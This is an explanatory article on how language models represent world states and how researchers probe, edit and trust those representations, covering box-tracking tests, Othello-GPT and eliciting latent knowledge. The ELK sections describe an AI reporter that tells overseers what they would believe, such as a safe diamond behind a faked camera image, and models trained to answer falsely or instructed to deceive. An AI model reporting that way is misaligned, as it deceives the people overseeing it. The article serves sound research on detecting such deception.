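# How language models represent the state of the world, and how far people can read and trust those representations

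## What a world-state representation is and how researchers look for one

A language model is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable numbers, that predicts how a text continues. Much of the text it processes describes changing situations, in which people enter rooms, chess pieces move, or an apple goes from one box to another. A world-state representation is a record of such a situation in the numbers that the network computes as it processes the text. If the apple in a story has just been moved to Box 1, some pattern in those numbers may represent its new location and may affect which word the model predicts next. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, try to find such patterns and determine what they do.

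Research on world-state representations grew out of a dispute about meaning. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) argued that a system trained only on form, meaning strings of words without the things they refer to, cannot learn meaning. A blunter view, which *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes in order to reject, is that the model is a word counter on an enormous scale. On this view, it continues "The best pet is a" with "dog" because "dog" has so often come next. The mistakes of earlier models fitted this view quite well. In an example from *Language Models as World Models* (Andreas, 2024), Penny tells Janet not to buy Jack a top because he already has one. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, kept to the topic and gave the next line to the right speaker, but it had Janet offer to get Jack a top. The usual reply to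 the word-counter view is that training a network to predict the next word leaves open how the network does it, and a record of who owns what would plainly help. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) looked for such records as an empirical answer to Bender and Koller.

Researchers also hope to read the state that a model has recorded and compare it with what the model writes. Andreas describes an attempt with GPT-J, a small open model. Researchers read the occupation recorded at a person's name and used it to predict, before the model wrote anything, whether its text would contradict the biography it had just processed. For someone called Anita, the recorded occupation stayed "nurse" whatever the biography contained.

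### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting list of numbers for each. The starting list for "bank" is the same in a passage about a river as in a financial report, apart from some information about the token's position. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, so "mud" and "fish" can shift the list for "bank" towards the riverbank meaning. The second part, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), works on one token's list at a time, combining the information already in it and adding associations learned in training.

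Both parts add their results to the list they started from. For one token, leaving out some rescaling, the list after layer ℓ is

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

where a(ℓ) is what attention adds and m(ℓ) what the MLP adds. Researchers call this running list the residual stream, and they call the list at one layer and one token an activation. After the last layer the model converts the final token's list into a probability for every possible next token.

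Attention in these models covers only the current token and earlier ones. The activation at the first mention of the apple therefore cannot reflect a later sentence that moves it, so any record of the move must be in or after that sentence. Even at the right position, the fact can be hard to find, because an activation contains thousands of unlabeled numbers and a single fact may be spread over many of them. Researchers often use the linear representation hypothesis as a working assumption. It holds that a fact corresponds to a direction, meaning a fixed set of weights for those numbers, such that the weighted sum rises when the fact is true.

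### Boxes, and four questions about them

A widely used test comes from a dataset that Kim and Schuster published in 2023. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a version that starts by listing what is in seven boxes: "The apple is in Box 0, the peach is in Box 1", and so on. Three operations follow. One puts a watch into Box 1, one removes the jar from Box 2, and the last reads "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1." The text ends with "Box 1 contains the", and the model has to supply the contents.

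| | At the start | After the three operations |
|---|---|---|
| Box 0 | apple | empty |
| Box 1 | peach | peach, watch, apple |
| Box 2 | clock, jar | clock |
| Boxes 3 to 6 | television, brain, book, pin | unchanged |

Each column is a world state, meaning the facts that hold at one moment. No sentence states that Box 0 is empty, but this follows from the text. Ordinary stories also leave many facts open, such as the colour of the apple. Li and colleagues therefore distinguish a situation, which settles every fact, from an information state, which is the set of all situations that fit the text so far. In an information state, a proposition can be true, false or unknown.

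A model's answers alone are weak evidence about whether it represents the state of the world. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) points out that if no operation has affected a box, a model can answer correctly about it by copying from the opening description, and it reports those cases separately. On harder material, *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) finds that large enough models keep track of entities in stories more accurately than people do. That accuracy doesn't show how the models do it, which involves four further questions: whether the state is encoded in the activations, whether the encoded state is accurate, whether the model uses it to produce its output, and whether a person can read it.

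Finding that a model encodes a state does not show that the state is correct. Tang and colleagues found that when a text says an object is removed from a box, models mark the object as removed with little regard to which box was named. This shortcut gives right answers on the original dataset, where each object occurs only once. The researchers therefore wrote texts in which the hat is in Box 3 and an instruction removes a hat from Box 0, which has none. The hat should stay in Box 3, but CodeLlama-13B, an open model from Meta, wrongly treated it as gone in 84 per cent of cases, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B did so in 49 per cent.

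A model can also encode a state without using it. One layer may write the apple's location into the residual stream without any later layer using it. A researcher could then decode the location perfectly and learn nothing about why the model answered as it did.

People may also fail to read a state that is accurate and that the model uses. A model might store the apple's location as "with the peach" rather than "Box 1", and a search for box numbers would miss it. Something similar happened with a network trained on the board game Othello. Melanie Mitchell recounts in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that simple methods for reading the board state from the network worked poorly until researchers labelled the discs "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". Relabelling may not work for every pattern, because networks may represent concepts that people have no words for, as Barez, Wu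 and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

### Probes

The usual instrument for the first question is a probe, a small classifier that predicts one fact from an activation. A researcher runs the model on many texts whose true states are known, saves the activation at a chosen layer and token, attaches the correct label to each, and fits the probe to these pairs. The model itself stays frozen. The researcher then tries the probe on new texts. A linear probe for a yes-or-no fact computes a weighted sum,

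score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

and predicts "yes" when the score is above zero.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, the probe tested for the fact "the apple is in Box 1", and fitting had produced the weights (1, −1) with b = 0. A text in which someone moves the apple to Box 1 gives the activation (2, 1). The score is 2 − 1 = 1, so the probe predicts yes. A text in which the apple stays in Box 0 gives (0.5, 2). The score is 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, so the probe predicts no. A real probe does the same calculation with thousands of numbers. To choose among seven boxes, it computes one score per box and picks the highest.

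Researchers deliberately use simple probes. Mitchell explains that a more powerful probe could succeed even if the activations held only a compressed copy of the input, because it could recover the list of moves and work out the state itself. Its success would therefore not show that the model had worked out the state. A linear probe is far less able to work out the state itself.

A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, asks whether a hypothetical result of 87.8 is high or low. One possible baseline is the accuracy of the same kind of probe on an untrained model, which has the same architecture but random numbers in place of learned ones. Its activations still carry traces of the input words, which a probe can exploit. When Li and colleagues probed two trained models for the contents of beakers after a series of pourings, they recovered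 75.0 and 75.5 per cent of the beakers correctly. They recovered 64.9 per cent from an untrained model, and guessing that nothing had changed since the start gave 62.7 per cent. Training therefore accounted for only about ten points of the 75 per cent.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends comparing every interpretability finding with the result from a randomised network. The title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which a standard analysis of brain scans appeared to show a dead salmon responding to pictures of people. The paper gives a similar example in which a probe on a fully randomised language model still predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance. Its main concern is with results that are well above chance but unremarkable when compared with those from a randomised network.

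Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed another check. They gave each word an arbitrary label, which a probe can get right only by memorising, and defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. If a probe scores 90 per cent on the real labels and 85 on the arbitrary ones, its high score is little evidence that the model represents the property. Belinkov adds that the method suits properties of single words but extends less clearly to those of whole sentences, so the untrained model is probably a more natural control for a fact like the apple's location.

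These controls don't show whether the model uses the information a probe finds, because researchers fit the probe after the model is trained and don't examine what later layers do with the activation. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) notes that probes had found a fair amount of world state in language models, while the models' predictions suggested that they either lacked the state or did not use it. Andreas reports that probes sometimes recover a fact that the model gets wrong when asked, and that models answer some questions well even though simple linear readings find nothing.

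In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether the components a probe relies on also drive the model's answers. The probe reads truth and falsehood in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The researchers split the model's activations into components and removed some of them while the model, under instructions to deceive, answered "True" or "False". Removing components that both the probe and the model's answer depended on flipped between 13 and 27 per cent of answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing components that mattered mainly to the probe flipped 6 per cent, and removing random ones flipped 1 per cent. On held-out statements the difference was smaller, with 12.2 per cent of answers flipped by removing the shared components and 8.5 per cent by removing those that mattered mainly to the probe. The components the probe favours therefore have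 some effect on the answer but are a poor guide to what drives it.

### Interventions

Tiwari's test is an example of an intervention: the researcher changes an activation on purpose and checks whether the output changes as the supposed meaning predicts. One way is to erase whatever the probe reads. If w is the list of the probe's weights, the erased activation is

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

where h·w is the weighted sum from before and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. In the two-number example, (2, 1) becomes (1.5, 1.5) and (0.5, 2) becomes (1.25, 1.25). Both now score zero, and the probe can no longer tell the two texts apart. The activations still differ, though, and a second probe might pick up the difference, which is why researchers often fit and erase several times over. If the model then loses track of the apple, the erased information was doing some work.

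Tang and colleagues used erasure to trace the "removed" mark through sentences such as "Remove the jar from Box 2." Their probes could read the mark at both the object and the box number, and somewhat better at the box number. Erasing it at the object, in the earlier layers, brought the jar back into the model's answer, but erasing it at the box number did not. The mark at the box number is therefore an idle record, like the one in the earlier example.

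A null result like that needs careful interpretation, because a model may hold the same information in several places, in which case removing one copy changes nothing. Two other results help interpret this one. Reversing the mark at the box number also had no effect. For objects that an instruction had put into a box, however, erasure at the box number did make the model leave them out, so the method can work at that token.

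Researchers can also copy information from one run of the model into another, a technique called activation patching. They run the model on a text where the apple is in Box 1, save the activation, and insert it, or only the part along the probe's direction, into a run on a text where the apple is still in Box 0. With the numbers above, the second text's activation changes from (0.5, 2) to (1.75, 0.75), and the probe's score rises from −1.5 to 1. Researchers then check whether the model lists the apple among the contents of Box 1. Patching tests whether supplying the information at that spot is enough to change the answer, while erasure tests whether the model needs it there.

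If changing a representation changes the model's output, that is good but not conclusive evidence that the model uses the representation. Erasing one fact can damage others, and a model pushed far enough from its normal activations may produce nonsense, so Tiwari and colleagues counted a flipped answer only while the model still gave a valid "True" or "False". *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* raises a deeper problem. Large networks contain many overlapping routes to the same output, several incompatible explanations can pass the same causal test, and some causal methods have produced plausible explanations even of random networks. The paper recommends using more targeted interventions and also running them on the randomised copy of the model.

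## What theory says can be read from a model

The term "world model" has no settled meaning, so two researchers can agree on every probe result and still disagree about whether a network has one. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposed a definition that experiments can check and that concerns only what happens inside a network. Under this definition, a program that looks up every sequence of tic-tac-toe moves in a table would not count as having a model of the game, even though it would predict the next board perfectly.

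### The formal definition

Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner. The world, W, is a real living room. A camera turns the room into an image, so it acts as an observation function α from W to the inputs X. The control network is a function f from images to motor commands Y. To look inside the network, we split it at some layer into two functions, where f₁ turns the image into activations Z and f₂ turns those activations into commands. So f = f₂ ∘ f₁, with f₁ acting first.

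Now suppose a person looks at the room and marks the robot's position on a floor plan. The possible marks make up M, and the person's marking is a function φ from W to M. The activations contain the world model M if a function g recovers the same mark from them:

φ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

Two routes therefore lead from the room to the mark. One goes through the person, and the other goes through the camera, the first part of the network and the readout g. Both must produce the same mark. In the boxes test, W is the situation, α is the writing of the text, M is the list of what each box holds, and g is a probe. If a network represents the hat as gone while it is still in Box 3, the two routes give different results. The equation therefore requires the encoded state to be accurate.

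Without restrictions, the equation is too easy to satisfy, because one could pick any g and define φ as its output. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore require both functions to come from classes of simple functions chosen in advance. The usual choice for g is a linear function, as in a linear probe. φ starts from the real world and may have no mathematical form, so they accept any φ that a person can describe in reasonable terms, though they concede that this criterion is vague.

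Even then, the equation can hold for trivial reasons. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function recovers it from the raw input. When every text has the same layout, the starting contents of Box 0 fail this test because they are always the word at a fixed position, but its contents after several moves should pass. Tables of which words occur near which others already contain relations such as that between a country and its capital in roughly linear form, so they think it is still open whether the linear maps of places and dates that Gurnee and Tegmark found in language models in 2023 were learned in this sense. More surprisingly, a theorem by Floris Takens shows that if a system's state takes n numbers to describe and an observer records one number per step, then under mild conditions 2n + 1 successive readings contain a smoothly distorted copy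 of the whole state. A network that merely passed those readings along would therefore appear to have discovered the state.

A second condition rules out world models that the task forces on the network. A world model is "emergent" if no simple function recovers it from the network's output. A network that correctly completes "Box 1 contains the" must have the contents of Box 1 available, so finding them in its activations is unsurprising. Finding the contents of Box 2 in the same activations would be more interesting.

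Neither condition shows that the network uses the model. In the strongest version of use, M alone determines the output, which they expect only in small networks with artificial tasks. In the weaker version, M determines one aspect of the output. In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and found a single neuron that tracked the reviewer's sentiment. The network wrote negative text when they held the neuron at zero and positive text when they held it at one, so the neuron controls the tone without determining the next character.

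Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suspect that people can find at most a "local" world model in a general-purpose language model, meaning one that holds for some kinds of text and not others. They also allow the equations in their definition to hold approximately, so a network can satisfy the definition and still produce many of its answers by shortcuts. The definition doesn't cover whether a network represents how actions change states.

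### What training can be expected to produce

*When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025) examines when training leads a network to such a representation. The difficulty is that different representations can support exactly the same answers. Suppose an apple and a peach are each in Box 0 or Box 1. Let a be 1 if the apple is in Box 1 and −1 if it is in Box 0, and let p record the same for the peach. Let t = a × p, which is 1 when the fruits are together and −1 when they are apart. Since a = t × p, a network that stores (t, p) has the same information as one that stores (a, p). If both networks answer perfectly, their answers can't show which pair each one stores.

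Zhang and colleagues use simplicity to choose between the two representations, and they measure it by degree. Any function of variables that take the values 1 and −1 can be written as a weighted sum of products of those variables, and its degree is the number of variables in the longest product. If a network stores (a, p), "Is the apple in Box 1?" has degree 1 and "Are the fruits together?" has degree 2. If it stores (t, p), the degrees swap. The theorems assume that training finds the solution with the lowest total degree, counting both the representation and everything the network computes from it.

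On a single task, building a representation of the world never lowers the total degree, because a direct solution is at least as simple. With many tasks, the network can use the same representation for all of them. If the world has d hidden variables, a shared representation gives a lower total once it reduces the tasks' combined degree by more than d². For ten variables, 101 tasks that are each reduced by one degree would be enough. Zhang and colleagues regard next-word prediction as a large collection of such tasks.

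The best representation depends on the tasks. If every possible task is equally likely, all representations that keep the full information do equally well on average, since each makes some tasks easier and others harder. If simple tasks are even slightly more common, then as the number of tasks grows without limit, the lowest-degree solution recovers the hidden variables, except for their order and sign. A researcher would still have to find out which number stands for the apple and whether 1 means Box 0 or Box 1. Labelled examples provide this information when a probe is trained.

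These are strong assumptions. The input must determine every hidden variable, but a story may leave the colour of the apple undetermined. Every combination of values must occur in training, and the training must reach the exact minimum. A few tasks must also require the model to give a hidden variable more or less directly, although the share of such tasks needed shrinks exponentially as variables are added. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that in many settings the result holds without such tasks.

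The network's architecture matters too, because what is simple for the network has to match what is simple in the world. In one test, researchers replaced some of the activation functions in a transformer's MLPs with the identity and the square, which suit the equations of motion better. They trained this model and an ordinary transformer to predict the motion of balls in flight and in collision. Both fitted the training data almost perfectly, but the altered model made smaller errors on objects with new speeds and sizes.

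### Latent causal probing

Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, restated "the probe works" as a causal claim that the activations contain the state because the training texts came from a world with those states. Testing this directly would mean training a second model on texts from a world with different rules and measuring how far the probe's accuracy falls, but that takes too much compute for large models. They proved that, if the second world meets a certain condition, fitting a second probe to the same model is enough.

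Researchers trained a transformer with 350 million parameters on a million texts about a robot on an 8-by-8 grid. Each text showed the grid before and after a program ran, then the program itself, which had six to ten instructions such as "move" and "turn right". The texts never showed the grids in between. After training, the researchers used probes to try to read from the model's activations where the robot was at each step, which way it faced and whether a rock lay ahead.

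For comparison, Jin and Rinard invented a world in which "turn right" means turn left, "turn left" means move and "move" means turn right. They labelled the same kind of programs with the states the robot would have passed through there, and fitted new probes to the model's activations. If the activations held only the list of instructions and the probe worked out the rest, it should do equally well in both worlds, whose rules are equally complicated. The model's contribution is therefore

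accuracy on the real world − accuracy on the invented world

provided that the invented world is at least as easy for a probe as the real one. A positive difference then means that training on the real world put some of the information there.

By the end of training, the difference was positive for linear probes and for two deeper kinds of probe. For states six to ten steps into a program, which training texts sometimes displayed as final grids, the deepest probe was right about 51 per cent of the time and the difference was about 15 points. For earlier and later states, it was right about 58 per cent of the time, but the difference was only about 7 points. Raw accuracy alone would suggest that the model represented the earlier and later states better, but the difference reverses that ranking.

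The result depends on the choice of invented world. When Jin and Rinard swapped only left and right, the difference was lost in noise, because the robot mostly traced a mirror image of its real path and the labels hardly changed. They therefore treat one positive result from a valid comparison as sufficient, and don't count a null result as evidence against the model. Outside artificial worlds, it is often unclear what the comparison would be, since nobody knows, for example, what English text would look like if "dog" were an adverb. The method also traces where the information came from but doesn't show whether later layers use it.

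### Eliciting latent knowledge

All of this requires someone who knows the true state, but the facts most worth reading from a model may be ones that nobody can check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), sets out this problem, often shortened to ELK, with a story about a vault.

Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI system that guards a diamond by operating a vault's machinery. Its predictor takes a camera recording and a planned series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. Some plans end with the diamond stolen and a false image in front of the lens. People who review the predicted video see a safe diamond, but the predictor must somehow represent the tampering to predict that video correctly. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a network that uses the predictor's internal computation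 to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to label with confidence.

Two different reporters would do equally well in that training. A direct translator converts the predictor's representation of the diamond into an answer. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer.

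| Case | Where the diamond is | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: nothing happens | in the room | yes | yes |
| Training: an obvious theft | gone | no | no |
| Later: a theft behind a false image | gone | no | yes |

The translator and the simulator give the same answers on every training case, so they have the same training error, and the labels provide no basis for preferring the translator. If the people who label the cases make mistakes, the simulator fits the labels better because it reproduces those mistakes.

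Christiano and colleagues tried to fix the training through a kind of game where one side proposes a method and the other describes a case where it would fail. One proposal is to have the person who planned a deception label it, since that person knows what an onlooker would miss. This catches a reporter that imitates an ordinary onlooker, but not one that imitates the best-informed human reasoning possible. The second kind of reporter still fails when a theft exploits physics that no human understands.

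Another proposal is to favour simple reporters, because a translator only has to locate a few human concepts in the predictor, while a simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But the translator's size grows with the predictor's picture of the world, while the simulator's size depends on the human's. For a large enough predictor, the simulator is simpler, so the preference for simplicity that Zhang and colleagues rely on need not favour honest answers.

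Penalising reporters for relying on the last stages of the predictor's computation might also help, because those stages contain the finished video, while the fate of the diamond should be settled earlier. The counterexample is a robber who disables the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody can notice. Disabling the camera settles what people will believe before it is certain whether the diamond will be stolen. The penalty would therefore favour a reporter that reports what people will believe. Christiano and colleagues were less sure of their argument against checking a reporter's answers for consistency across many inputs, and called that argument "very far from watertight". In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50 per cent.

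Under their strict standard, one conceivable failure is enough to reject a method, however improbable. The argument therefore shows that good performance on human labels cannot guarantee honest reports, but gives little indication of how often training would go wrong. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) makes that limit precise. It calls an answer truthful if it matches the world and honest if it matches what the system's own model of the world makes most probable. If the evaluator's errors in training follow a learnable pattern, every system that performs optimally under all conditions simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no errors in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a simulator. This second result assumes that the training method judges systems by behaviour alone and has no preference between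 equally capable ones. Methods that use the network's internals fall outside the theorem, and the paper suggests interpretability as a source of feedback.

An honest reporter would also be no more accurate than the predictor it translates. *Is ELK enough?* describes plausible predictors for which even a direct translator would answer "yes" no matter where the diamond physically was.

### Models trained to answer falsely

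Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built a small version of the problem in which they knew the answers. They took eight open models and trained each separately on twelve sets of two-choice questions. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained the name Bob. On addition questions, for example, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high.

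Mallen and colleagues then trained linear probes on Alice's easy questions, where the correct answer and the model's answer coincide, so a probe could learn either one, much like the reporter in the vault. On Bob's hard questions, the two answers differ. Each probe's score was the chance that it ranks a random true case above a random false one, which is 0.5 for guessing. A probe that followed Bob's answers scored 0.53 against the truth, and one that read Alice's answers to hard questions scored 0.87. The best method closed 75 per cent of that gap, reaching roughly 0.79. When trained on Alice's questions of every difficulty, the probe closed 89 per cent of the corresponding gap on Bob's questions.

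So the probes mostly behaved like translators, although they could have read the false answer, which the models had to compute in order to give it. They closed 92 per cent of the gap on sentiment questions and 40 per cent on science questions. Probes on middle layers followed the truth more reliably than probes on late ones. Two methods that look for truth without labels closed only 15 and 36 per cent of the gap when researchers fitted them to Alice's and Bob's questions together. A separate detector, fitted only to Alice's easy questions, distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of 0.95. Such a detector would warn a user to distrust an answer but would not supply the right one.

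The vault is a harder case than Bob's errors. Those errors came from lightly adjusting models that had already learned to add, and they involved concepts people share, such as a correct sum. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it, and recovered the word both by questioning the model and by examining its activations. The secret word was also something a person could recognise on sight.

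People may need these methods less when they ask more capable models ordinary questions. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a model's belief about an event from a large number of its responses, then checks how much of that belief's predictive power a single stated probability retains. The stated probability retained over 90 per cent for the best models and much less for weak ones. This is good evidence that strong models' reports are consistent with their other behaviour. It doesn't rule out a human simulator, because a model that consistently acted on what people would believe would also pass this test.

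*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes telling the model during training how good the oversight of each answer is, then specifying an ideal evaluator when the model is used. No such evaluator took part in training, so the method relies on the model generalizing correctly beyond the best oversight it has seen, which the vault argument gives reason to doubt.

### When the concepts do not match

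A direct translator can exist only if something in the predictor's computation corresponds to the human concepts being asked about. Christiano and colleagues describe an easy case in which the predictor records what is at every point in space, while a person thinks in terms of "in the vault" or "out of the country". The reporter can look up the diamond's coordinates and check which description covers them. In a harder case, a predictor might forecast events from principles of sociology that never mention individual people, so a question about one person's wishes would have no obvious counterpart in its computation. They worried most about a messier mismatch, in which people would not recognise the predictor's internal patterns as concepts at all. When ARC announced the report, it named the mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty. *Prizes for ELK proposals*,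 ARC's call for solutions, attributes all the counterexamples to a mismatch between the two models.

Under the formal definition, a mismatch means that no simple g leads to a φ that people can describe. One can then allow a more complicated g, at the risk that g computes φ itself instead of reading it from the model, or accept a φ that nobody can describe. The learnability theorems don't rule out a mismatch, because they favour the variables that make a network's common tasks simple, and these may not be the ones people use. For example, if most questions about the two fruits asked whether they were together, the same reasoning would favour t over a, and a person looking for the apple's box could recover it only by multiplying two numbers.

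The severity of this problem depends on how much the model's concepts overlap with people's. *core assumptions of elk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) presupposes that "diamond" is a natural concept for the predictor as well as for people. Without this, it argues, the problem has no solution, because nothing would distinguish a translator from a simulator. A discussion under *implications of automated ontology identification* similarly requires a method to work only if the predictor computes something close enough to the human concept. Friedl and colleagues avoid the difficulty by assuming that the system and its developers have the same variables, and they doubt that "honest" has a meaning for a question about a variable the system lacks.

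Some overlap is likely for the diamond, because its location affects what the camera records, so tracking it helps a model predict well. There is less reason to expect overlap for a concept that matters to people but makes little difference to the predictions. In small artificial worlds, researchers can check directly by working out what an ideal predictor would have to represent and then looking for it in the model. This includes quantities without an everyday name, such as the ideal predictor's probabilities for each hidden state.

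## Experiments on models trained in small worlds with known states

Board games suit this kind of check because their rules determine the complete state after every move. Researchers can label each activation with the contents of every square. They can also calculate which moves would be legal if one piece were a different colour, so they know in advance what a successful intervention should produce. In 2021, Toshniwal and colleagues trained a language model on lists of chess moves and inferred from its mostly legal predictions that it tracked the board, but they didn't examine how its activations might record the board. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) examined the activations of a model trained on a simpler game, Othello.

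Two players, Black and White, play Othello on an 8-by-8 board. A player must place a disc so that it and another disc of the same colour enclose a straight line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. One move can therefore change squares several spaces from where the disc lands.

### Othello-GPT

Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a transformer with eight layers and 512 numbers in each activation, to predict the next move from the moves so far. Each move was one of 60 tokens, one for every square except the four that start out filled. The training data contained no board, colours or rules, and the tokens carried no information that C4 is next to B4. One version was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 140,000 championship games, but neither was trained to win.

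After training on random games, the model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 5.17 per cent for the version trained on championship games and 93.29 per cent for an untrained copy. To test whether the model had memorised games, the researchers retrained it without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. The error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

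They then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20 per cent of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the 27 to 29 per cent on an untrained network. Probes with two layers got only 1.7 per cent wrong at the seventh layer of the trained model, compared with 26.2 per cent on the untrained one. If these more powerful probes had worked out the board themselves from traces of the moves, they should have done better on the untrained network too.

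To find out whether the model used this record, Li and colleagues edited it. They picked a square, such as E6, and adjusted the activation at the last token in small steps until the probe classified the square as black instead of white. Editing one layer was not enough, because later layers also use unedited activations and could restore the old disc. The researchers repeated the edit at every layer from the fourth to the eighth. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it missed. Over 1,000 cases, the model averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit.

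In another 1,000 cases, no legal game can reach the edited board, and the average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The training games could not have included such boards, so this is strong evidence that the model computes legal moves from the recorded board rather than just recalling sequences.

Researchers disagree about how much this shows. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng cited the Othello work in support of the view that large language models build world models, and connected this with a qualified claim that they understand the world. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that the edits show that the model acquired a board representation and uses it for prediction, but argues that calling it a world model doesn't establish any further kind of understanding. The experiment also gave the model millions of examples of a single world with 64 squares and fixed rules. It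 shows that next-token training can produce an accurate representation of the world's state, which the model uses. It leaves open whether such training does the same for a story about an apple, because a language model's training text describes countless situations, many of them only once.

### Mine and yours

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the linear probes had failed because their labels gave the colour of each disc. The model predicts moves for both players in turn, and it records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. The probes' failure had seemed to show that the model stored the board in some complicated form.

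The opening of a game shows the difference. Black starts with discs on D4 and E5, and White with discs on D5 and E4. Black plays C5, which traps the white disc on D5 between C5 and E5 and turns it black. It is now White's turn.

| Square | Before C5, Black to move | After C5, White to move |
|---|---|---|
| C5 | empty | black, "yours" |
| D4 | black, "mine" | black, "yours" |
| D5 | white, "yours" | black, "yours" |
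| E4 | white, "yours" | white, "mine" |
| E5 | black, "mine" | black, "yours" |

The disc on D4 keeps its colour but goes from "mine" to "yours" because the turn has passed. D5 changes colour and remains "yours".

Suppose one number in the activation is 1 when the disc on D4 is "mine" and −1 when it is "yours". A black disc there gives 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's, while a white disc gives −1 and 1. A linear probe for "black" can't separate the colours using this number, because both colours produce the same two values. Adding a number for the turn, 1 for Black and −1 for White, doesn't help, because colour is then the product of the two numbers and a weighted sum cannot multiply them. A two-layer probe can compute this product, which probably explains why the earlier non-linear probes worked.

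Linear probes using the labels black, white and empty stayed at about 75 per cent accuracy through most layers. Probes using mine, yours and empty reached 99 per cent at layer four and 99.6 per cent at layer six. The model's attention also fits the new labels, since some attention heads (the units that bring in information from earlier tokens) attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's.

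The new labels also made editing simpler. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction to the activation at each layer. This left 0.10 errors on average, about the same as the earlier method. To erase a disc, they added the "empty" direction, which left 0.02 errors, compared with 0.11 for the earlier method.

Guessing could account for part of the probe's 99 per cent accuracy, since choosing the most common colour for each square at each point in the game gets 61.8 per cent right. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes rescaling every probe's score as

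(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

where the floor is what simple features of the input already predict and the ceiling is the best possible prediction from the whole input. If the floor is the 61.8 per cent from guessing and the ceiling is 100, because the moves fully determine the board, a probe that gets 99.6 per cent of squares right recovers about 99 per cent of the available range. A floor that drew on more of the input would be higher and would lower that figure.

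Reading 64 squares with three labels each takes 192 directions. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, asked whether these are 192 separate facts or combinations of shared parts. Their probe gives square s and label c the score

score(s, c) = rₛᵀ B f_c

where rₛ is a list of numbers for the square, f_c is a list for the label, and B is a table that the probe computes linearly from the activation. The same three label lists serve the whole board. Two numbers per label were enough for 99 per cent accuracy, with one separating empty squares from filled ones and the other separating the two players. Swapping a label in B and translating the change back into the activation altered the predicted moves as the rules require, even with several squares edited at once.

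The result suggests that the model reuses one code for "mine" across squares, but the saving is modest. Two directions per square, or 128 in all, would be enough without this reuse, because only the differences between a square's three scores matter. This probe used a table of 104 numbers.

### How the model works out the board

Othello-GPT can't update the board one move at a time, as a person following a game would, because a game can have 60 moves and the model has only eight layers. Empty squares are easy to track, since each token names the square it fills. After the first attention step, a probe can tell empty squares from filled ones with 98.9 per cent accuracy. Ownership of the filled squares is harder to track, because it depends on every earlier capture.

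In 2024, researchers argued that the model does this with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of rules that each cover a small part of the board, rather than a compact procedure. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a single neuron in an early layer that applies one such rule. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes the model's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule ignores who owns the discs on B4 and C4, so it is sometimes wrong and later layers have to correct its errors. It also covers only those squares, so the same pattern one row over needs another rule.

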